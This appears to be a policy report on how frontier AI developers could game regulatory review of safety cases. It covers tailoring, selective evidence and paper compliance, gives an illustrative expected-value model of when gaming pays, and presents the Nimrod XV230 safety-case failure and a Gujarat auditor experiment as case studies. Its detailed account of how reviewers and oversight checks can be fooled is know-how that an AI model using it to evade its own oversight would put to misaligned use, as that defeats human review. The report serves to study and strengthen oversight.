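# Developer incentives to game the approval of safety cases for frontier AI

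## What a safety case is and what a developer gains by gaming its review

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and firms in petrochemicals, rail, aerospace and defence later took it up. Researchers and companies now propose it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The firm seeking permission normally writes the case. It knows the system better than any reviewer and gains the most from approval.

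*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the developer has to establish, for instance that a certain risk stays under a certain limit. Arguments break that claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and explain why the evidence bears on each. The evidence can be test results, expert judgements, forecasts or records of how the company works. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe, so reassuring test results without an argument do not count as a safety case.

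Buhl and colleagues' own AI example concerns a chatbot that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the chatbot has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The claim is supported by an inability argument, which holds that the model is too weak to do such harm even if it tried. Experts set a threshold for each dangerous capability, such as skill at cyber-attacks, and tests place the model below every threshold. As evidence, the developer attaches the test report and scripts, the record of the expert consultation, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much tools could improve the model after release. The case lapses once improvements to the model use up a stated safety margin. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be sound. A reviewer might question where the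 thresholds are set, whether the tests drew out everything the model can do, and whether the margin is large enough.

The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides whether to approve it. Sometimes one regulator both reviews and decides. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate. Nuclear regulators also commonly comment on early drafts.

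### Approval run by run

Suppose a government halts all frontier training and allows each training run (one continuous process of training a model) only once a reviewer has accepted the developer's safety case for it. This is an approval regime in the strict sense, which forbids an activity until the applicant's case succeeds.

A safety case due before training is harder to write than the chatbot example, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The developer has to argue from smaller models, forecasts, the safeguards around the run, and promises to stop if tests along the way go badly, so the reviewer has less to check. But a case due this early would at least let the reviewer examine engineering decisions while the developer can still change them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which approaches AI from the study of safety-critical engineering,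 criticizes most AI safety cases for considering only whether a finished model behaves badly in tests. It points out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as one step among many.

As of early December 2026, no known law requires developers to have a safety case accepted before they train a frontier model. European Union law requires developers to manage the risks of their systems, but not to get this approval before training. In the United States, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Tam's *United States*, a blog post for the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists state requirements, none of which is approval before training. For example, California requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois will require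 yearly independent audits from 2028.

The nearest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they describe a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, which under the House bill generally means one trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. After the pause, developers would file plans before development and need final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that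 they would also need government authorization to develop a covered model. This comes close to the regime imagined here, though the new regulator would still have to decide what a filing must contain. Both versions of the bill were in committee in November.

Other plans would require approval before release rather than before training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, of which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. They say this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, although The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. They may mean informal pressure, since CNA reports that in June Washington forced the developer Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly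 three weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal duty to assess risks before training, but according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the power to block would apply to releases and deployments. OpenAI has called for safety cases before training runs. A regime that approves each training run therefore remains hypothetical, though parts of it have serious advocates.

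### Tailoring, selective evidence, paper compliance

Every applicant tries to persuade the reviewer, and an honest developer with a safe system should. Gaming is conduct that raises the chance of approval without making the system safer or the reviewer better informed. For example, rewriting an argument to hide its weak step is gaming, but clarifying a muddled argument so that the reviewer can find the weak step is not, even if it helps the application.

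Tailoring means shaping the argument to fit what reviewers will accept rather than what is true. A safety case leaves plenty of room for this because the developer chooses the line of argument and sometimes even the objective. If reviewers are known to trust capability tests, a team may submit an inability argument because it will pass, even if the team privately relies on its safeguards and doubts that the tests capture the model's full ability. Regulators can encourage tailoring unintentionally. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators might publish guidance on the standard arguments they find acceptable, which would help honest applicants but also show others what to imitate.

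With selective evidence, the argument may be sound, but the developer runs, chooses or reports tests so that only favourable results reach the reviewer. For example, it might test a model under five set-ups, find that the model crosses a danger threshold in one of them, and report only the other four. Each reported number is correct, so a reviewer who reruns a reported test will get the same result and learn nothing about the omitted one.

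Paper compliance means that a developer produces the required document without doing the safety analysis it is meant to record. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become bureaucratic exercises in confirming what everyone had already decided. A British inquiry reached a similar verdict on the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers could do the same by accident if they start writing the safety case only when the model is finished and the decision to release it is nearly made.

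The drift matters even when it is accidental, because confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and crediting evidence for what one already believes, produces much the same documents as deceit. A team that gets an alarming test result might suspect a bug, look for one, find something and rerun the test. When a result is reassuring, the team files it without the same check. No single step is dishonest, but the alarming results get more scrutiny than the reassuring ones. The task encourages this bias because the team's job is to argue that the system is safe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

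A reviewer usually cannot tell whether a one-sided safety case reflects deliberate concealment or sincere misjudgment. The difference still matters, because the threat of punishment may deter someone who knows he is hiding a result but does little to deter someone who really believes the result was a bug.

Buhl and colleagues leave open whether fixed rules would be harder to game than safety cases. Rules have loopholes, but a review that relies on judgement will sometimes pass a bad case and leaves more room for undue favours. They also note that regulators who do not have to specify good practice themselves may come to depend on the industry for their knowledge. This dependence is one way a reviewer can be captured, meaning that it gradually comes to serve the interests of the firm it reviews.

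### When gaming pays

For the deliberate kind, the incentive fits in one line. Let Δp be the amount by which gaming raises the chance of approval, V the value of approval to the developer, q the chance that someone detects the gaming, F the penalty if they do, and c what the gaming itself costs. Gaming pays when

Δp × V > q × F + c

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI. Suppose approval of a run is worth $500m to the developer, gaming the review raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, and the chance of detection is 10%. The expected gain from gaming is 0.20 × $500m, or $100m. If gaming itself costs nothing, the expected penalty outweighs that gain only when the fine exceeds $1bn, which is twice the value of the approval.

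Rearranging gives the smallest penalty that deters, (Δp × V − c) / q, which rises steeply as the chance of detection, q, falls. If detection were 50% likely, a $200m penalty would deter the same developer. At 1%, the penalty would have to be $10bn, which many firms could not pay and a regulator might not dare to impose. Tailoring need not involve a false statement, so q may be close to zero, in which case no penalty is large enough. The remaining option is to shrink Δp by using reviewers who are not swayed by tailored arguments.

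Paper compliance also changes the calculation because it saves money. Suppose an honest analysis costs $30m and a hollow document costs $5m. Then c is minus $25m, and the developer gains even if the hollow document is no more likely to pass than the honest one. At 10% detection, the penalty would have to exceed $250m to outweigh the saving. A firm might do this with a system it believes is safe, without wanting to mislead anyone about the risk.

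V depends on what the developer expects to follow a refusal. If a refusal only means doing more work, V is the value of the months lost and may be modest. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, so some delay is evidently tolerable. V is largest for a developer that thinks a refusal would be final, or that a rival would use the delay to pull ahead.

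Gaming also harms the reviewer and everyone else who relies on an approval, because it makes the approval weaker evidence of safety. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all proposed runs are safe enough, and that review without gaming passes 90% of the safe runs and 30% of the unsafe ones. A quarter of approved runs are then unsafe. If gaming raises the pass rate for unsafe runs to 50%, that share rises to about 36%.

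### What pulls the other way

One reason for honesty that the inequality leaves out is that an accident would hurt the developer too. Gaming can get an unsafe run approved, and the firm would then bear part of the damage through lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps closure. If that loss is $10bn and a wrongly approved run has a 1% chance of an accident, the expected loss per approval is $100m, which is a deterrent but too small to outweigh the $500m value of approval. The chance of an accident would have to reach 5% to cancel that value. This calculation counts only the developer's losses, which can't exceed what the firm owns, while most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people outside it. Confirmation bias weakens the deterrent further, because a team that has convinced itself the run is safe will put the chance of an accident near zero.

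Staff who care about safety make gaming harder to do and easier to detect. Selective evidence in particular works only if everyone who ran the omitted tests stays silent, and any one of them can refuse to sign or tell the reviewer. How much they help depends on what happens to those who speak up and on whether staff notice the problem. They may miss it if they joined the company because they think it is the most responsible developer, since that gives them their own reasons to want its model approved.

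Staff also have different incentives from their employer. An engineer who leaves out a test result does not collect $500m, so the threat of prison or a ruined career can outweigh any likely bonus, even when the chance of detection is low. The Sanders–Casar bill includes such penalties. The Standard reports up to 20 years in prison for individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions and a ten-year ban from the AI industry for others, and Tom's Guide mentions that companies could lose their authorization to operate. A slanted safety case might not count as such a breach, however, and prosecutors would find it hard to prove recklessness against someone who had merely been too optimistic.

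Reputation with the reviewer may be the strongest of these forces in a regime that approves one run at a time, because the developer will need approval again. If being caught once lowered its chances of approval by 30 percentage points on each of four later runs worth $500m each, the expected loss would be $600m. In the worked example, a fine of a little over $400m would then be enough, down from $1bn. This works only while the developer expects to return. A developer that believes the next model will decide the race, or that is running out of money, has little reason to protect its reputation. Over repeated reviews, the developer also learns which arguments the reviewer likes, and the two sides have time to grow comfortable with each other.

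## The Nimrod safety case and the review that condemned it

The Nimrod MR2 was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force first used to patrol the sea. Between April 2001 and March 2005, its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence produced a safety case for it, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes official findings that the work cost more than £400,000. Eighteen months after the work ended, a fire destroyed one of the aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard that killed them, and the project team had graded it as tolerable.

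Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialised in aviation, investigated the loss of XV230 for the Defence Secretary and reported in October 2009. His report, usually called the Nimrod Review, is the main source on how the safety case went wrong. In its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames incompetence, complacency and cynicism. He also concludes that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

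### The fire

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil and gas industry, Haddon-Cave (2013) describes the last minutes of Nimrod XV230's flight on 2 September 2006. The aircraft had just refuelled in mid-air. Within 90 seconds the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. Within a minute the aircraft lost cabin pressure, and within two minutes a crew member reported flames behind the engines on the right side. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a nearby Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

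That compartment, the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, contained a duct at roughly 400 degrees. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, ran into the bay and touched the duct, although it could have come from a leaking fuel coupling instead. Enemy forces near the crash site cut the examination short and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. British air accident investigators and the United States Air Force Safety Center confirmed the main conclusions.

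The design flaws accumulated over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. XV230 had been in service since 1969, and the RAF would probably have retired it before 2006 if the replacement aircraft had not been late. Safety cases were supposed to reveal such old flaws, and regulations of September 2002 made them compulsory for military aircraft.

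### What BAE Systems did

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, and the ministry's project team carried out the third. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said more loosely that the ministry outsourced the safety case entirely. But the division of work described in the Review matters, because the ministry's own staff made the last misjudgment.

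Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If a certain kind of accident has not happened in 30 years, its chance of happening could still be nearly 10% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about twelve years when work on the safety case began, and twelve years without an accident cannot rule out a chance of 20% a year. Because the assumption made the answer seem settled, writing the safety case became a matter of filling in forms.

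According to Haddon-Cave, BAE Systems planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners. It left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had shown they were under control, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning nobody had given them a risk grade. The two groups overlap, and hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was in both. This was paper compliance, because BAE's engineers had identified and numbered H73 but had not properly assessed it.

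BAE Systems then presented the work as finished. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that they could sign the task off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. Many of these carried only a vague recommendation for further work. This was selective evidence, and it is the only step that Haddon-Cave's summary describes as deliberate concealment. The project team and QinetiQ could probably have found the numbers in BAE's reports, since Haddon-Cave also criticizes them for not reading the reports properly. BAE's managers therefore didn't need to falsify anything. They only had to leave the total out of a spoken summary, at what Haddon-Cave described as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, because their audience would not check it.

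The sums were small for a company of BAE's size. The whole exercise cost the ministry about as much as a modest house in London, and BAE Systems stood to gain little beyond payment and the end of a tedious job. But concealment took almost no effort and the people at the meeting were unlikely to detect it, so even a small gain could make it worthwhile. Haddon-Cave writes of doubts about the company's ethical culture rather than reducing the managers' motives to money.

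### What the project team and QinetiQ did

The project team was the ministry unit responsible for the Nimrod. It was BAE's customer, reviewed BAE's work and wrote the third phase itself, so nobody's only job was to question the result. Its leaders had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. They ignored their own safety management plan and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave calling the ministry's monitoring of BAE the "antonym of intelligent".

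The team also drew up the safety case without help from the operators and engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best. Haddon-Cave found that very few of them knew the safety case existed. Maintenance crews might have pointed out how often fuel couplings leaked. After a history of leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, people had stopped being alarmed by them, which safety researchers call the normalization of deviance.

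After BAE's handover, the project team had to grade the outstanding risks itself, and it graded H73 as "Tolerable". Such a grade combines an accident's severity with its likelihood, so a catastrophic hazard can still pass if the assessor thinks it unlikely enough. The team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that the assessors had rated an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable". Army Technology reported him as saying that it should have had a higher rating, which would have led to further action. According to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the assessors gave that rating at a meeting in August 2004, and Baber said that, with hindsight, nobody would have passed the aircraft as safe to fly.

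The team had a chance to correct the grade in November 2004, when a hot duct ruptured in another Nimrod, XV227, about four months before work on the safety case ended. Haddon-Cave calls this incident a missed wake-up call. A team using the safety case to think about risk would have reopened its entries on hot ducts.

The misgrading of H73 is harder to classify than BAE's silence. It would count as tailoring if the team had chosen "improbable" to get the hazard past a reviewer, but Haddon-Cave's summary describes sloppiness and complacency, and the team had no demanding reviewer to please. It better fits paper compliance caused by confirmation bias, because the assessors believed that the aircraft was safe and graded the hazard to match.

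QinetiQ was supposed to question the safety case as independent adviser, but it never clarified what that role involved. The person it sent to the critical handover meeting was poorly briefed and asked no searching questions. It did not check whether BAE Systems had graded risks appropriately or supplied evidence that it had reduced them. QinetiQ later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports, in breach of the relevant regulations and standards. Haddon-Cave calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". By signing, it falsely assured the ministry that an independent expert had examined the safety case.

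### Faults common to military safety cases

The Review lists twelve faults that Haddon-Cave saw in military safety cases generally, not only in the Nimrod's. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that he attributed these faults to "a significant proportion" of such cases. That phrase is a judgement, not a count, so the list shows what kinds of fault occurred but not how often.

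Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases were too long, used obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They often cost far more than the risk or modification at issue justified. He suggests that consultants made them long partly to justify their invoices. Although he does not dwell on it, length also helps in gaming approval, because a reviewer with limited time is less likely to find the weak step in a long document.

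Other faults concern who did the work and how. Project teams routinely hired outside consultants, some of whom had never seen the type of aircraft, and made too little use of the crews and maintainers. For old aircraft, the writers relied on decades-old design papers and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and age. They followed a fixed format to satisfy the rules, and in some consultancies secretaries prepared the document. Auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was right. The finished safety case went on a shelf and nobody updated it.

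The fault on the list closest to tailoring is that authors argued the platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and so tended to give the customer or designer the answer they wanted. This could happen without anyone lying. A consultant who hopes for the next contract has an incentive to reach the expected conclusion, and a customer who already believes the aircraft is safe has no reason to object.

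Haddon-Cave acknowledged that others had made many of these criticisms before. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, heard similar evidence in his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective. Another witness said auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice, and rarely asked whether the safety case was adequate. The rail industry had discussed these faults publicly in 2001, but they reappeared in the Nimrod safety case, which BAE Systems and the ministry wrote over the following four years.

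Tim Kelly, a researcher at the University of York who helped to develop the method, had also published a warning before the Review appeared. His article *Are Safety Cases Working?* describes seven traps, which Haddon-Cave summarizes:

- The apologetic safety case explains away a known defect because redesign would be too expensive or politically awkward.
- The document-centred view treats the document as the goal, when the goal is a convincing safety argument.
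- An approximation to the truth claims, for instance, that all hazards are acceptably controlled, and points to a hazard log where the position is messier.
- Prescriptive safety cases have become routine, with a parade of detail that does not amount to an argument.
- Shelf-ware is a safety case so inaccessible that nobody ever consults it again.
- An imbalance of skills arises when a project has people to build the argument but nobody able to attack it.
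- The illusion of pictures occurs when a large coloured diagram of the argument gives its makers and readers false confidence.

The apologetic safety case is a form of tailoring, because its author has already decided not to redesign the system and looks for arguments to justify that decision. An approximation to the truth can be a form of selective evidence, and the term describes fairly well how BAE Systems presented its open hazards. The document-centred view, routine content and shelf-ware are forms of paper compliance. The other two traps, one of which is an imbalance of skills, make reviewers less able to catch these problems. Some researchers would now address that imbalance in AI by commissioning a counter-case, a structured argument by someone outside the applicant's team that the system is not safe enough.

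### The Risk Case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep the safety case but rename it the "Risk Case", so that the people writing it would set out to manage risk instead of assuming the aircraft was safe. He wanted the military regulator to own one concise Risk Case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and backed by a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed services would write it, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. They would also take back any safety case that industry was managing.

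His six principles, abbreviated as SHAPED, are that a Risk Case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. He also replaced the ministry's formal definition, which required a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe, with one that required only "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is a British legal standard under which an operator must reduce a risk until the trouble, time and money of reducing it further would outweigh the benefit.

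The change in wording drew on advice from Kelly and his colleague John McDermid, who thought that an author should argue that the risks are under control and say where they are not. Reporting an open hazard is then part of the author's task. Under the old definition, an open hazard undermined the author's conclusion, which gave the author a reason to hide it.

These measures mainly address paper compliance. Gaps are harder to hide in a short document, and crews who help to write it can object when it does not match the aircraft. The measures do less about selective evidence, since a manufacturer can still withhold what it knows from a service that writes its own Risk Case. A home-grown safety case would not by itself have saved XV230, because Ministry staff misgraded H73. A regulator that owns the Risk Case also has to judge work for which it is responsible. Haddon-Cave's answer to that problem,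 given elsewhere in the Review, was an independent airworthiness authority and what he called a questioning culture, where people at every level ask "what if?" and "can you prove it?".

### Whether the format invites the failure

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of engineered systems, drew a harsher conclusion and argued against safety cases in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She wrote it after advising the American inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases. Her main objection is that asking someone to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, and that an author can always find some supporting evidence, even for a dangerous system. In Leveson (2014), *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, she listed this bias first among her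 arguments and said that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect.

Leveson's alternative is to make the developer follow a prescribed process. She wrote in a second post that this avoids the bias, because the applicant does not choose which information to give the regulator and cannot ignore negative evidence. For the Nimrod, a rule that nobody may sign off a safety case while any hazard remains open would have stopped the 2004 handover, whatever BAE's managers said in the meeting. But the project team could have satisfied that rule by grading H73 as tolerable, as it did next. Under either system, somebody has to judge how likely an accident is, and confirmation bias can affect that judgement.

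Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod safety case was a misuse of the format. Peter Wilkinson, a safety consultant, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Nimrod was a seriously flawed model of a safety case regime and that Leveson gave it too much weight. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, but says that British and Australian offshore regulators deal with it by rigorously challenging each safety case. He adds that prescriptive rules are just as difficult to prove, since they amount to a claim that whoever follows them will be safe. Wilkinson knows these regimes well but is not neutral, since he helped to develop the British one and was the main architect of the Australian regulator.

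Blaming misuse is a reasonable reply to a single accident, but it is less convincing if misuse is common. One defender of safety cases conceded this on the same mailing list, in *Fwd: Measurement + Control*. The post argues that setting out the reasons for thinking a system safe helps to combat confirmation bias, because others can then examine them, but it admits that "that's not proper use of safety cases" becomes a weaker defence each time it is repeated. *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* tries to list what the two sides disputed. It says that every form of safety assurance needs strong review, and takes Leveson to mean that strict prescription makes this review less work. On that reading, both sides would expect a safety case regime to fail if its reviewers behaved as QinetiQ did.

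Neither side has much evidence on how safety cases perform overall. Leveson wrote that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, but Wilkinson points out that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. He cites a 2003 literature review for the British safety regulator that found good support for the view that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards. The review found mixed views on whether they improve safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost. Wilkinson grants that major accidents are too rare, and have too many causes, for anyone to isolate the effect of a safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, also consider it an open question whether safety cases work. They reject some objections as based on false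 premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write a safety case at the end, but they find the objection about confirmation bias credible.

Haddon-Cave blamed the Nimrod safety case and the culture of "paper safety" around it, but in 2017 he called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management", provided that people use them properly. Some critics have drawn a broader conclusion from the Review than he did. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss.

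### Objections to the Review

The executive summary criticizes ten people by their posts: three managers at BAE Systems, three members of the project team, two people at QinetiQ and two former heads of the ministry's logistics organisation. The London Review of Books took this as proof of independence, even though Haddon-Cave worked in ministry premises with some seconded staff. It also noted that the Review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers. That makes the naming easier to question, because people faced lasting damage to their careers without the formal procedure of such an inquiry. The naming is also harder to defend because Haddon-Cave himself told the oil industry that it is easy to blame the person holding the screwdriver and that investigators have to look for organisational causes. He did look for them, but a reader who remembers ten culprits may miss that others in the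 same posts could have acted the same way.

Another dispute concerns when the decline began. Chapter 13 of Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) traces the weakening of airworthiness to the period from 1998 to 2006, when a defence review led to constant reorganisation and a target of cutting output costs by 20% in five years. Some critics date it earlier, pointing to June 1993, when, by their account, the RAF's chief engineer disbanded a committee that set the priority of safety modifications without regard to cost. Haddon-Cave was free to examine that earlier period, because his terms of reference, which the critical web page *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* reproduces, reached back to the introduction of the Nimrod MR2 in 1979.

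His own evidence partly supports the critics. The chapter cites an internal Nimrod report of 1998 that already described low staffing, declining experience and general overstretch, problems that must have taken time to develop. If the critics are right, the ministry's ability to judge safety cases had been shrinking for a decade when it made them compulsory in 2002. The failure would then be due less to spending cuts after 1998 and more to a long loss of engineering expertise.

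BAE Systems accepted part of the criticism. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company admitted failings in how it had applied its internal procedures between 2001 and 2004, took full responsibility for them and apologized. It also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. This is strictly true, since the wreckage is gone, but it does not excuse the safety case, because BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73, which was a catastrophic hazard whether or not it destroyed XV230. Haddon-Cave thought that the company had been "in denial" throughout his inquiry, according to *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an article archived by News Sniffer. QinetiQ at first said only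 that it would study the report and seek to learn from it.

### British military safety cases after 2009

The government accepted almost all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations, and the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate airworthiness. The new name for safety cases did not last. The authority's handbook, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the term Air System Safety Cases, and the ministry-wide guidance is titled *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024).

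More of the substance survived. The aviation handbook has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on both the Nimrod and Kelly's traps, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for civil nuclear inspectors has an appendix on such pitfalls. The ministry's procurement guidance covers what to do if a safety case concludes that a system is not safe enough, a result that the people who prepared the Nimrod safety case never seriously considered. The current edition of the general guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), requires regular review of risk assessments, more often where the risk is greater. These texts show that the lessons reached official guidance, but not whether project teams follow them. Lord Cullen's findings on the railways had been public for years, yet they did not prevent the failings of the Nimrod safety case.

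The Nimrod MRA4, the aircraft meant to replace XV230, provided an early test of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. In September 2010, according to a press report copied into the forum thread *Nimrods had 'critical fault'*, ministry inspectors checking BAE's safety case found a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, much the same danger that had probably destroyed XV230. If the report is accurate, BAE had left a well-known hazard unresolved a year after the Review. Unlike the earlier project team, however, the ministry had checked the aircraft before it entered service instead of relying on BAE's account. The episode supports Haddon-Cave's demand for a customer able to question its supplier more than it supports his SHAPED principles, since BAE had still written the safety case.

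In November 2011 the ejection seat of a Hawk jet from the RAF's Red Arrows display team fired while the aircraft was on the ground. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Sean Cunningham, died because an overtightened bolt had jammed the mechanism and his parachute failed to open. The seat's maker, Martin-Baker, later pleaded guilty to breaching health and safety law by not adequately warning the RAF of a known risk, and was fined £1.1m in 2018. The RAF's own engineers can only assess the risks they hear about, so a safety case written in-house can't account for risks known only to the supplier unless the supplier has a duty to disclose them.

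The army's Ajax armoured vehicle is a more troubling case, since most of its trials took place long after the reforms. The ministry halted trials in 2020 and 2021 because noise and vibration were harming soldiers, some of whom needed treatment for hearing loss. It paused use of the vehicle again in November 2025, after about 30 soldiers reported symptoms on an exercise. The Military Aviation Authority had no authority over Ajax, a land vehicle, so the injuries do not show that the aviation reforms failed, but they suggest that the rest of the ministry had not learned the Review's wider lesson about priorities. The ministry's own health and safety review of Ajax found in December 2021 that its procurement system did not treat safety as equal to cost, schedule and military capability.

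## Auditors paid by the firms they audit: the Gujarat experiment

QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, signed off work it had not read. One case cannot show how often outside reviewers are lenient with their clients, or whether different rules would make them more careful. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment that investigated both questions in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work. Under the new rules, auditors filed far fewer false readings, and the dirtiest factories polluted less.

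### The old audit system

In 1995 farmers took the Gujarat government to court for failing to stop factories dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, a non-profit that helped to fund the experiment. In response, the Gujarat High Court ordered yearly outside audits of the plants most likely to pollute. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB), was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

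Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The audit team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the plant's air and water emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the GPCB. The system had several safeguards. Team members needed technical degrees, and the GPCB recertified every team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

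Regulators, auditors and plants nevertheless all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some people said a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

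Plants bought audit reports to comply on paper, and the GPCB, which considered the reports useless for enforcement, gave them little more than a formal review. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the GPCB did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to ensure that audit data "does not collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

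### How the experiment worked

Duflo and colleagues worked with the GPCB in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned half of a provisional list of 633 plants to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010. They then removed ineligible plants from both halves using the same criteria, which left 233 plants under the new rules and 240 under the old ones.

The new rules had four parts:

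- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Pooled payment.** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about the 20% chance, but the colleges did not announce their visits.
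- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Back-checking 20% of visits misses most individual false readings but is likely to catch an auditor who falsifies them repeatedly. If an auditor invents the results of ten visits and each has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is checked is about 89%.

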